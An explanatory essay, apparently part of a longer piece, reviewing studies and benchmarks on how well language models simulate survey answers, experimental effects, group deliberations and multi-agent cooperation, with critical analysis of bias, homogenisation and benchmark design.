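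The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B profile information a little at a time. Both the individual and the population predictions generally improved, with smaller gains as the profiles grew. But in 18 of the 69 steps (26%), one type of prediction improved while the other got worse. Some of these changes were only 1 or 2% and could be due to chance, but others were substantial.

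In one step on the immigration question, the accuracy of Qwen's predictions for individuals rose by about 9%, but Qwen's distance from the human distribution also grew, from about 0.20 to 0.22.

| Answer | People | Qwen, shorter profile | Qwen, longer profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
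| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

"Quite good" is a common answer, so predicting it more often can make a model right about more people. But the model was already predicting it too often, and the longer profiles made it do so even more.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of simulated people. The distance from the human distribution fell quickly at first, then levelled off once there were around 50 to 100 simulated people. When they drew samples of the same sizes from the real respondents, the distance kept falling towards zero. This matches the formula $b^2 + \sigma^2/N$ for a biased model, so a firm that buys 400,000 simulated answers instead of 400 may gain very little accuracy about its customers as a whole. A large sample can still be useful for studying small subgroups, since a sample of 400 would include only a handful of people from each.

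This study compared the models' predictions with the respondents who had complete profiles, without applying the weights that survey researchers use to make a sample match the national population. The results therefore show how well the models reproduced those respondents, who may differ somewhat from the country as a whole.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A firm often cares less about how many customers like a product than about which of two messages would persuade more of them. This comparison may be easier to predict, because the model's bias affects it only if the bias differs between the messages. If the model overestimates support by 0.05 for both messages, the error disappears when the firm subtracts one result from the other.

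Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) published the largest test of this, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in *Nature* in July. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. An effect is the difference in average answers between groups shown different material. The German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* that the researchers gave GPT-4 the design of each experiment and profiles of invented participants, with their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would with real ones.

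The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive. GPT-4 had probably not just memorised the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended.

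GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size, writes Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology in a commentary on the study. This error doesn't lower the correlation. If three messages really raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A firm that only wants to choose the best message can still use the predictions, but a researcher who relies on them to plan an experiment could recruit far too few participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. Human forecasters made the same mistake, taz reports, so a researcher can't avoid it just by asking colleagues instead.

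Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower across the 606 effects in these studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's produced the most accurate forecasts.

The researchers present the method as a supplement to experiments on people and warn about bias and misuse. Accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to put people off a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone choose the most damaging one from a list.

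Other studies have found similar results for GPT-4. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared its forecasts with those of 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the model before it. Such findings can therefore change a lot from one model to the next.

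Models' predictions are more doubtful for interactions, which are effects that depend on something else, as when a discount attracts new customers but annoys loyal ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 also picked the right outcome for about 78% of a set of field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender or outside the West. In both cases, the model was weaker where the answer depended on differences between people.

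### Why simulated people are too alike

A firm that checks only averages may never notice homogenisation. Madden cites an early finding by Bisbee and colleagues that simulated survey answers showed unnaturally little variation. Madden also cites early work by Aher and colleagues, who found that simulated participants' answers clustered too tightly around the correct answer to questions that real people often got wrong.

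One cause is that a short profile can lead a model to stereotype. Suppose half the customers are students and half are pensioners, and 60% of students but only 40% of pensioners would buy the product. If a model is told only which group each customer belongs to and always picks the likelier answer, it will predict that every student buys and no pensioner does. The predicted total is still correct at 50%, but everyone within a group gets the same answer, and the difference between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100. The total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers is 0 for the customers as a whole and 0.4 for each group.

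In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, their answers varied less than those of real members. The answers also tended to resemble what outsiders imagine the group would say. The researchers trace this partly to the training data, since people seldom state their identity when they write online. A phrase such as "a blind woman" therefore appears more often in text about blind women than in text by them. Changing the prompt, for example by using a name in place of an identity label, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

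The second cause is training towards answers that people prefer. In its first stage of training, a model learns to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real text and $q$ the model's. This quantity becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write, so the model has to cover minority answers too. Later training, in which the model receives rewards for good answers, typically minimises a divergence with the two distributions the other way round. A model can then drop an answer at little cost, because an answer with a probability near zero adds almost nothing to the sum. Hu and colleagues regard this as the reason why assistants predict divided opinions badly.

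The rewards narrow the distribution even if training reaches its target exactly. In the standard version, the target multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that 50% of customers are in favour, 30% are indifferent and 20% are against, and raters like enthusiastic replies, so that $r/\beta$ is 2 for the first answer and 0 for the others. After training, the model will predict about 88%, 7% and 5%, which leaves out most of the critical customers.

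This may also explain the low scores on Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories, since developers train assistants not to express such views. But the failure isn't inevitable, since GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on SimBench's questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above its average.

### What human data can repair

A developer can counteract some of this by fine-tuning a model on people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this to make Socrates, the Qwen model that learned so little about individuals (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Their dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After training, the model's predicted distributions for studies it had not seen were 36% closer to the human ones. When the training data included other conditions of the same study, the improvement was 71%. The accuracy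 gap between demographic groups also shrank by about 11%.

Socrates evidently learned from fine-tuning how answers to such questions tend to be distributed, but not who gives which answer. The firm can therefore use the model to forecast the answers of the whole population, but not to choose which customers to contact.

Training a model on one kind of human data doesn't guarantee that it will predict another kind well. Centaur, which was trained on data from laboratory experiments, kept its base model's ability to predict divided opinions. It scored 8.54 on SimBench, better than the base model but well below the 16.56 of the ordinary assistant made from the same model. The assistant did best on questions where people agree. Madden warns that a model tuned on one kind of task may only become a more specialised mimic. taz reports that the sociologist Josef Brüderl told the Science Media Center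 he fears a degenerative process in which findings from simulated data shape the next round of simulated data.

Another approach leaves the language model as it is and adds the missing variety separately. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model to supply a reference answer to each question. A second, smaller model, trained on human answers, then generates a deviation from that answer for each simulated participant. *CrowdLLM* reports more realistic distributions of answers in voting, product ratings and data labelling. Adding random variety alone would not be enough, because the simulated participants could differ from one another as much as real people do without matching who differs and how.

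The firm could also ask 100 real customers, have the model predict the same 100, and use the average difference to correct its other predictions. If the 100 are a random sample, this removes the shared bias, which no number of simulated customers can do. But the firm could simply use the 100 real answers on their own, so the model is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, $n$ real answers become worth

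$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

answers, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's predictions and what individuals say. If $r$ is 0.6, the 100 customers are worth 156. At 0.197, the correlation that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, they are worth 104, so the firm would do about as well by asking four more people.

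## How well can a model predict what a particular group will do?

Errors about individual customers can cancel out in a forecast for a thousand of them. But the launch meeting produces a single decision, and the four people making it influence one another. To predict that decision from what they have said so far, an assistant has to infer what each person thinks, how they will respond to one another, and what the group will do as a result.

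*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps separately, using 240 invented scenarios, each with a dialogue, a picture of the people talking and 13 questions. The scenarios cover eight themes, including conformity, power and the spread of information. The questions fall into seven levels, of which the first three concern the beliefs, desires and intentions of individual members. Levels 4 to 7 concern tension beneath polite conversation, the effects of hierarchy and procedure, what the group will do, and why things turned out as they did.

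Seven experts, most of them in psychology or organisational behaviour, outlined the scenarios, gave the characters private intentions and wrote the correct answers. Language models then played the characters to produce the dialogue, and an image generator drew the scene.

### A committee that approves a study it doubts

One scenario closely resembles the launch meeting. Five members of a university ethics committee discuss a study in which students fill in a questionnaire and receive a "learning report". A student may read that she is less prepared than others in her year, although this may not reflect her real performance. The researcher wants to see whether such messages lead students to seek tutoring, and the consent form doesn't explain this clearly.

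The chair, Dr Park, first mentions that the researcher hopes to launch the study before next month's course registration. Professor Chen worries that students won't know what they are agreeing to. Dr Kim finds the liability waiver too broad, and Martinez, from student affairs, thinks the messages could upset students who are already under pressure. Sarah, the community representative, says her own child might not understand the form. Each of them then backs down because nobody else is formally objecting. They approve the study, and three ask for their concerns to go into the minutes.

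| Level | Question | Part of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | What does Chen come to believe when nobody objects formally? | His concern may not be strong enough to stop the project |
| 2. Desire | Why does Martinez never ask for a revision? | He doesn't want to be the one who stops the project |
| 3. Intention | Why do members put their concerns on record but vote to approve? | To protect themselves without blocking the study |
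| 4. Group tension | Why do uneasy people drift towards approval? | Each takes the others' restraint as a sign that the problem is minor |
| 5. Structural constraint | Why does a committee that exists to stop risky studies let this one through? | Each member sees one part of the problem and waits for another field to confirm it |
| 6. Collective outcome | What will the members do first if students complain? | Point to the concerns they put on record |
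| 7. Cause | Why did they approve a study that worried all of them? | They shared the duty to act so widely that nobody acted |

The members are waiting for one another, like the people in Granovetter's crowds, and the result is a trip to Abilene.

The dialogue already contains the committee's decision, so predicting it isn't part of level 6. Besides the question about complaints, level 6 includes one about what would change if any one member could force a revision. In another scenario, a senior neurologist has already led his colleagues to treat an abnormality on a brain scan as a tumour, and the level 6 question is what will happen if the discussion continues in the same way. In both examples, the model has to understand how the meeting has gone so far, which is easier than predicting what an undecided group will do.

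### Models compared with people

Levels 1 to 4 and level 6 use multiple-choice questions with four options. A model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right combination of options, so a random guess succeeds one time in 15 (6.7%). On levels 5 and 7, the model writes a short answer, and GPT-5 marks it out of 100 against the experts' answer. The table gives the scores of people and five of the 11 models.

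| Level | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | 91.7 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| 2. Desire | 90.5 | 74.1 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| 3. Intention | 88.4 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| 4. Group tension | 89.4 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |
| 5. Structural constraint | 90.1 | 56.9 | 47.2 | 59.7 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
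| 6. Collective outcome | 89.2 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 44.1 | 34.3 |
| 7. Cause | 88.1 | 61.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

GPT-5 scored 72–77% on the questions about individuals and 45–61% on those about the group, while people scored near 90% throughout. All the other models also scored lower on the group questions. On levels 4 to 6, scores were lowest in the scenarios about power and conformity.

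The change of format on levels 5 and 7 doesn't explain the drop. On the multiple-choice questions alone, GPT-5's average falls 26.6 points, from 74.4% on levels 1 to 3 to 47.8% on levels 4 and 6, while people's average falls 0.9 points. Averaging over all the group levels makes GPT-5's drop look smaller, because it scored higher on the two levels with written answers.

The strict marking makes the drop look larger. If a model judges each option correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability $p^4$. On this assumption, GPT-5's score of 74% on questions about an individual means it judges about 93% of the options correctly, and its score of 45% on questions about a group's future means it judges about 82% correctly. The difference is still large, because the share of options it misjudges rises from about one in 14 to between one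 in five and one in six.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Tang and colleagues conclude that more capable models won't close the gap on their own, but their figures are mixed. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did at least as well on level 6 as GPT-5, which supports their conclusion. But three successive versions of a small Qwen model scored 17.2%, 31.7% and 34.3% on the same level, and GPT-5 beat its smallest version by 12.5 points.

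Later models are much better at tracking individual beliefs. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 on a strict measure. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3, and people score 87.5. The test doesn't cover group outcomes, so it is unclear whether these models would do better than GPT-5 on levels 4 to 7.

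### Expecting a sensible agreement

Tang and colleagues sampled 100 wrong answers to level 6 questions from GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B and sorted them into three types. In 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's, the model predicted that the group would converge smoothly on a rational decision. In others, the model correctly predicted that the group would reach an outcome its members didn't want, but attributed this to somebody's irrationality or bad faith rather than to the group's structure. Fewer than 8% of the errors were incoherent choices.

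The researchers see the expectation of smooth agreement as direct evidence of "linear superposition bias", their term for assuming that a group's behaviour is the sum of its members' intentions. Additive predictions rest on this assumption. But if the three types cover all of GPT-4o's errors, at least 44% of them came from blaming individuals. In those cases the model correctly saw that the outcome would differ from what the members wanted, so it can't simply have been adding up their wishes.

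There could be different reasons why a model wrongly predicts that a group will agree smoothly. If it added up the ethics committee members' private doubts, it would predict that they would send the study back for revision. If it treated their polite remarks as sincere, it would predict that they would approve the study because they were satisfied with it.

A model may mispredict a group's decision because it gets members' private views wrong or because it fails to account for how members influence one another. An experimenter could separate these causes by telling the model every member's private views. If its forecasts became accurate, its main problem would have been working out those views. If it still wrongly predicted a sensible decision, its problem would be accounting for members' influence on one another. A developer needs to know which problem a model has, because better models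 of individual people would fix only the first.

Training could also make models too optimistic. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training may make a model less likely to predict that a group will do something destructive or irrational, and propose running the same scenarios on versions of a model with and without this training. Instruction tuning has a related effect on survey questions, where it improves predictions of agreement much more than predictions of disagreement. However, the errors in which the models blamed individuals show that they often did predict a bad outcome.

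Or models may be bad at making forecasts from mental states, whether or not a group is involved. They had this trouble with Mary and the mouldy Pringles. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in natural conversations by giving models a description of people's mental states, without the conversation itself, and asking how the conversation would continue. Models were good at inferring mental states but struggled to make forecasts from them. This can't fully explain the results on groups, because scores also collapse on level 4, where the published questions are about tension already present in the discussion and don't require a forecast.

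### Scenarios built to go wrong

The experts designed the scenarios so that reasoning from individual intentions would fail at critical points. This is an efficient way to test whether a model can recognise such failures, but it does not show how often they happen in real groups. An additive forecast would usually have been right for the groups choosing a student president, for example.

The usefulness of such a model depends on how often false consensus occurs. Suppose that 10% of meetings end in false consensus, and that a model detects 90% of these but also flags 20% of the meetings where agreement is genuine. In 1,000 meetings, it would give 90 correct warnings and 180 false ones. If nearly every scenario in a benchmark contains a hidden failure, this model will get an excellent score, and so will one that flags every meeting.

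The correct answers are also only expert judgements, because the committee and the student complaints are fictional. The human scores come from five people with postgraduate degrees in psychology, sociology or human-computer interaction. They scored 89.2% on level 6, so people with this training largely agree with the benchmark's answers about how such a group would behave. This doesn't show that they could predict what a real committee would do, and the study doesn't compare them with people who lack such training.

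Some of the answer key's judgements are hard to defend. In the tumour scenario, the key accepts the option that the junior doctor thinks the diagnosis may be coming faster than the scan can support, but rejects the option that she thinks the room may be settling on the diagnosis faster than the scan warrants. A model that chooses both gets no credit. This is a level 1 question, though, so it lowers the scores for individuals and makes the drop look smaller.

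The answers may also follow a pattern. Option A is among the correct answers in all 28 multiple-choice questions from the published examples. A model that always chose A, B and D would get 8 of the 18 questions about individuals and 3 of the 10 about groups right without reading them. Twenty-eight questions are too few to show that the pattern holds across the benchmark. If it does, the true baseline for guessing is far above 6.7%, and part of the gap in scores between levels could come from the answer key.

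The written answers on levels 5 and 7 raise separate doubts. GPT-5 marks all the models' answers, including its own, although Gemini 3 Pro still scored higher on both levels. GPT-5's marks correlated at 0.76 with those of human experts on 100 answers, which is good but leaves room for error. The instructions also limit models to 50 words, while the experts' explanation of the ethics committee's failure is more than twice that length.

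Despite these problems, the benchmark gives good reason to think that these models are worse at explaining a troubled group than at explaining its members. The fall from level 3 to level 4 is large and appears in all 11 models, while the people who answered the same questions had no such trouble. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about how accurately the models would forecast an ordinary group's decisions.

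### What the pictures contribute

Tang and colleagues repeated the test without the pictures. People lost 4.0 points on average, GPT-4o lost 1.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.5. The researchers conclude that current models suffer from "severe visual blindness".

People do seem to have learned more from the pictures than the models did. But if a question can be answered from the dialogue, a small drop in score without the pictures doesn't show that a model can't interpret them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their material can be partly solved from the text alone. People who had only the text still scored 85.3% on level 6, far above GPT-4o's 48.6% with both text and pictures. Difficulty interpreting the pictures therefore explains little of the gap between people and models on group outcomes.

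The pictures are also a limited test of body language, because each shows the characters' expressions and postures at a single moment and can't capture the timing of a nod.

### Checks against real groups

Researchers in this field often use invented material. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that take part in conversations among several people, criticises tests of theory of mind for relying on synthetic data. *MeetingToM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings from the AMI Meeting Corpus. In most of these recordings, four people play members of a design team at an imaginary company, a group much like the team deciding about March.

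The test covers one person's mental state, whom a speaker is addressing, and whether the group has reached a consensus. A model has to distinguish genuine agreement from *pseudo-consensus*, in which people appear to agree but hide their dissent because of social pressure. The models in the study had persistent difficulty with this distinction, with hidden attitudes, and with using non-verbal cues.

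Asking about both kinds of agreement is an improvement, because a model can't do well by labelling all agreement as insincere. But the correct answers are harder to establish than in an invented scenario, where the writer decides what each character secretly thinks. A recording doesn't show participants' private opinions. If annotators judge these from the same speech and behaviour that the models receive, a high score means agreeing with observers, as it does in tests of body language. The dataset page for *MeetingToM* lists the annotations as forthcoming, so outsiders can't yet examine the labels. People playing a role also have less reason to hide their opinions than an engineer whose lead is in the room.

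Another approach is to start with groups whose final answers are on record. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each language-model agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion as its belief, and the agents then held the discussion again.

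In one of two follow-up analyses, covering 98 of the groups, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the real ones, by 34 percentage points in a chat mode and 44 in a reasoning mode. The gap remained when Shao changed the puzzle so that models couldn't rely on a memorised answer. On the changed puzzle, the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

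A replay by several agents differs from a forecast by one model, so this doesn't directly test the errors that Tang and colleagues found. But the simulations contained too much agreement even though the puzzle wasn't designed to produce false consensus. The agreement wasn't especially rational, so both results may reflect a tendency to portray people as agreeing, whether or not they agree on something sensible.

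### Treating the group as one actor

A forecaster can also use a group's past decisions to predict what it will do, without modelling its members. Somebody who has seen a team launch ten products on the date its lead wanted can predict that the eleventh will also launch on the lead's date, without knowing what the engineer thinks. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, apply this idea to organisations such as Boeing, the BBC, Cornell University and Real Madrid. They treat each one as a single actor with its own way of making decisions, which they try to learn from its past decisions.

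The GROVE benchmark contains 8,052 pairs, each with a situation and the decision an organisation took. The pairs cover 35 organisations described on Wikipedia and nine technology companies in TechCrunch news reports from January 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4.1 extracted the pairs and removed private actions, such as a chief executive buying a house. The earliest 70% of each organisation's decisions serve as its record, and the remaining 30% as the test.

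The method turns the record into a decision tree in four steps:

1. Group similar situations and decisions together.
2. Have a language model propose a rule for each group, with a condition for when it applies. One rule for Nintendo is that it adjusts launches or marketing in response to competitors, and its condition is that the company is trying to widen its audience.
3. Check each rule against the record. A rule stays if at least 65% of the relevant decisions support it and goes if fewer than 35% do. For rules in between, look for narrower conditions under which they hold.
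4. When a new situation arises, collect all the rules whose conditions it meets and give them to the model that makes the prediction.

GPT-4.1 then scores a prediction 100 if the real decision supports it, 50 if the two are unrelated and 0 if they conflict. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the organisations from Wikipedia and the second is for those from TechCrunch.

| Information given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
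|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation and a question | 61.5 / 78.5 | 83.0 / 89.7 | 64.0 / 85.9 |
| A summary of the record | 64.9 / 79.0 | 84.2 / 90.3 | 78.0 / 88.0 |
| The most similar past decisions | 62.0 / 84.2 | 81.5 / 85.2 | 74.1 / 75.9 |
| Rules from the decision tree | 68.7 / 85.7 | 87.2 / 92.0 | 79.2 / 89.4 |

The tree had the best average in all these comparisons and with five other models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With the small Qwen model, it also did best on coarser measures, such as whether the decision was proactive or reactive. But it raised GPT-5's scores by only 4.2 and 2.3 points compared with no record, and by only 3.0 and 1.7 points compared with a simple summary. GPT-5's training data may already cover much of the history on Wikipedia, but it is less likely to cover the events reported by TechCrunch, and the tree helped GPT-5 less on those.

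High scores on GROVE also don't necessarily mean that the forecasts are precise. The marking favours vague predictions, because many different decisions would support them. According to one of the rules for Nintendo, the company tends to adjust its strategy, products or prices in response to competition and market changes, which is true of nearly every company. A prediction unrelated to the real decision still gets half marks.

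Some descriptions of situations may also reveal the answer, despite the researchers' checks. In their worked example, the model has to predict that Nintendo will rename its Ultra 64 console the Nintendo 64, but the description already includes the name change. Human checkers found such leaks rare in the TechCrunch material. The automatic marking is also reasonably sound. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as people in 73 of 100 cases, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 78.

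Organisations change, and more than half of the organisations drawn from Wikipedia behaved more consistently within a period than across periods. Zou and colleagues therefore updated the trees with more recent decisions, which raised the small Qwen model's average score from 68.6 to 72.1. Building new trees from scratch gave 67.0.

A short record of a group's decisions can lead to worse predictions than no record. For Airbus, a tree built from the few available decisions scored 61.4, while a model with no record scored 75.0. A tree adapted from the airline British Caledonian scored 83.3. Organisations in the same industry apparently behave alike often enough that a tree built for one can help predict what another will do.

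The benchmark includes only organisations with at least 100 recorded decisions, far more than a team of four is likely to have made about launches. For the March meeting, an assistant might have to rely on rules drawn from other product teams. If one rule is that such teams usually go along with their team lead, the assistant might predict the launch correctly without inferring anybody's opinion. But it would then have no basis for inferring that the engineer disagrees.

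## Do groups of language-model agents behave like human groups?

When a team has no long record of decisions, a forecaster can simulate its meeting. One copy of a language model plays the lead, another plays the designer, and so on, and the forecaster counts how many of a hundred simulated meetings end with a decision to launch in March. The forecaster doesn't have to work out beforehand how the engineer will respond to the accountant, because the simulation generates the response. The forecast is only good if the agents influence one another as people do. Shao's replays of human discussions give a reason to doubt that they do, because the agents agreed far too often.

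### Building a simulated group

An agent in this research is a language model together with a program that tells it what has happened and carries out its choices. To build a group of agents, a researcher has to decide:

- what profile each agent has, such as a job, an age or a starting opinion
- how much of the past each agent's prompt includes, which serves as its memory
- what the agents can do (speak, vote, pick a number) and what follows from it
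- who meets or observes whom, which makes up the network.

The program then works in rounds. It writes a prompt for each agent, collects the answers, calculates the results and adds them to the agents' memories. Usually one model supplies all the agents, so they differ only in their prompts and in the model's random choice of words.

These decisions affect the outcome. An agent that remembers only the last round can't retaliate for anything that happened earlier. If every agent hears every other, an early speaker can sway the whole group at once.

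### A dilemma on a lattice

The most detailed comparison with people comes from Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They repeated a large human experiment from 2012 with agents in place of the players. Each player has a position in a network and chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The choice applies to all of the player's neighbours, and each neighbour adds to the player's earnings:

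| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 7 | 0 |
| Player defects | 10 | 0 |

A player with four cooperating neighbours earns 28 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. Defecting never earns less than cooperating in a given round, but if everyone defects, everyone earns nothing. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation.

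One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other was uneven, with 604 players who each had between two and 16 neighbours. Theorists had expected the uneven network to encourage cooperation, but people cooperated about equally in both. Each network also had a control version, in which players got new neighbours every round.

Each agent's first prompt reads like instructions for a human player, including a 20-second time limit. It calls the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise the game. Later prompts list what the agent and its neighbours chose and earned in the previous round.

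Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tested nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models' cooperation rates varied widely, and qwen3:32b cooperated the most. llama4:16x17b, a version of Meta's Llama 4, came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its agents' cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's had, and it again ended at similar levels on the two fixed networks.

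The individual players were less similar. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Uneven network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

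On the lattice, some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, while the agents all behaved much alike. Even 0.069 overstates how much the agents differed, because identical players would also differ somewhat by chance. If every player cooperates independently with probability $p$ in each of $T$ rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}.$$

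The human games lasted 50 to 70 rounds, according to *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, a later simulation study. With $p = 0.291$, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.054 to 0.064. The 625 agents therefore varied little more than 625 copies of the same biased coin would. They also repeated their previous choice 57.9% of the time, close to the 58.7% expected from such coins, while people did so 64.0% of the time.

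Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison using simulated players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate. They measured how far the resulting distribution of cooperation rates was from the human one. In three of the four conditions, the random players' distribution was closer to the human one than the language-model agents' was. The random players had the advantage of being given the right average, but they had no information about the game.

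The agents also used different decision rules from people. The researchers calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. Among lattice players who had just cooperated, the agents' probabilities typically differed from people's by 0.40. Among those who had just defected, the typical difference was 0.24, and the agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people.

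Groups with similar averages can still be very different, as with the customers who love or hate a launch. Hardly any of the lattice agents are reliable cooperators, so a campaign that asks reliable cooperators to set an example would have hardly any to ask.

### Choosing the model after seeing the fit

The best of nine models will look good partly by luck. If each had a 10% chance of landing that close to the human average by accident, there would be a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one would. The researchers chose llama4:16x17b for its fit on the lattice, so its average there can't count as a successful prediction.

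The other three conditions are a fairer test because they weren't used to make the choice. The agents' averages differed from the human ones by 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04, about as close as on the lattice. But using the human average from the lattice, 0.368, as the prediction for all three conditions would have given errors of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.05, which is slightly better overall. In the uneven network, new neighbours also lowered cooperation among people but raised it among agents. The study gives little reason to think that this model could forecast cooperation in a new setting.

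Selection makes the negative findings more convincing, because the researchers gave the agents the best available chance and they still varied too little and followed the wrong rules. A model with a worse average could have had more realistic individuals, though. The researchers checked this for qwen3:32b and found that its agents were also too alike.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced some agents with players who choose at random, because some people in the original experiment may have played that way. With half of the lattice players choosing at random, the typical error in the cooperation curve fell from 0.098 to 0.057, and the distribution of cooperation rates moved much closer to the human one. The match with people's behaviour after cooperating kept improving until 90% of the players were random. Random players cooperate half the time, so they raise a low average, and mixing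 two kinds of player automatically adds variety. The researchers rightly warn against treating this as a correction that makes the group behave like a human one.

### Electing a leader

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, compared groups of people with matched groups of agents on a decision closer to the launch meeting. They recruited 748 people for Lost at Sea, an exercise about surviving a shipwreck, and put them in groups of four. Two members of each group were men, and the other two were women or people who used other pronouns. The groups went through four steps:

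1. Discuss the exercise in an online chat.
2. Rate from 0 to 10 how much they want to lead. The two highest become candidates.
3. Rank the candidates to elect a leader.
4. Do a further task, in which the leader's score determines the group's reward.

Everyone did the final task, so the researchers could tell who would have been the best leader. Members appeared under their own names and pronouns in 88 groups, and under animal names such as Bear in the other 99.

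Each person had a counterpart agent with the same demographic profile. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another version left out the profiles. The table shows how often each kind of group elected a man.

| | Names visible | Names hidden | No profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | – |
| Gemini | 61% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude | 57% | 73% | 52% |

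Men and others did about equally well on the task, so the human groups that could see names were favouring men. Their leaders scored 14.5% below the best member on average, partly because the best member hadn't volunteered and partly because the group had passed them over. Groups passed over the best member less often when names were hidden.

Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT mirrors because they reproduced human choices along with the bias. With names visible, Gemini's groups elected the same person as their human counterparts 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and their leaders fell short of the best member by about as much as the human groups' leaders did. GPT's groups also matched the human choice more often than chance, but they elected men exactly half the time, so they did not reproduce the overall preference for men.

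When names were visible, groups of Claude agents seldom chose the same leader as the human groups, but the leaders they chose scored only 2% below the best member. Qian and colleagues conclude that Claude used the identity cues to compensate for bias, and they call it a "mask".

A simpler explanation may be that Claude's groups chose good leaders mainly because their members all performed alike, which would be another case of homogenisation. In the study's own figures, at least one man and at least one other member tied for the best score in 93% of Claude's groups, compared with 36% of the human groups. When several members tie for best, almost any vote elects one of them.

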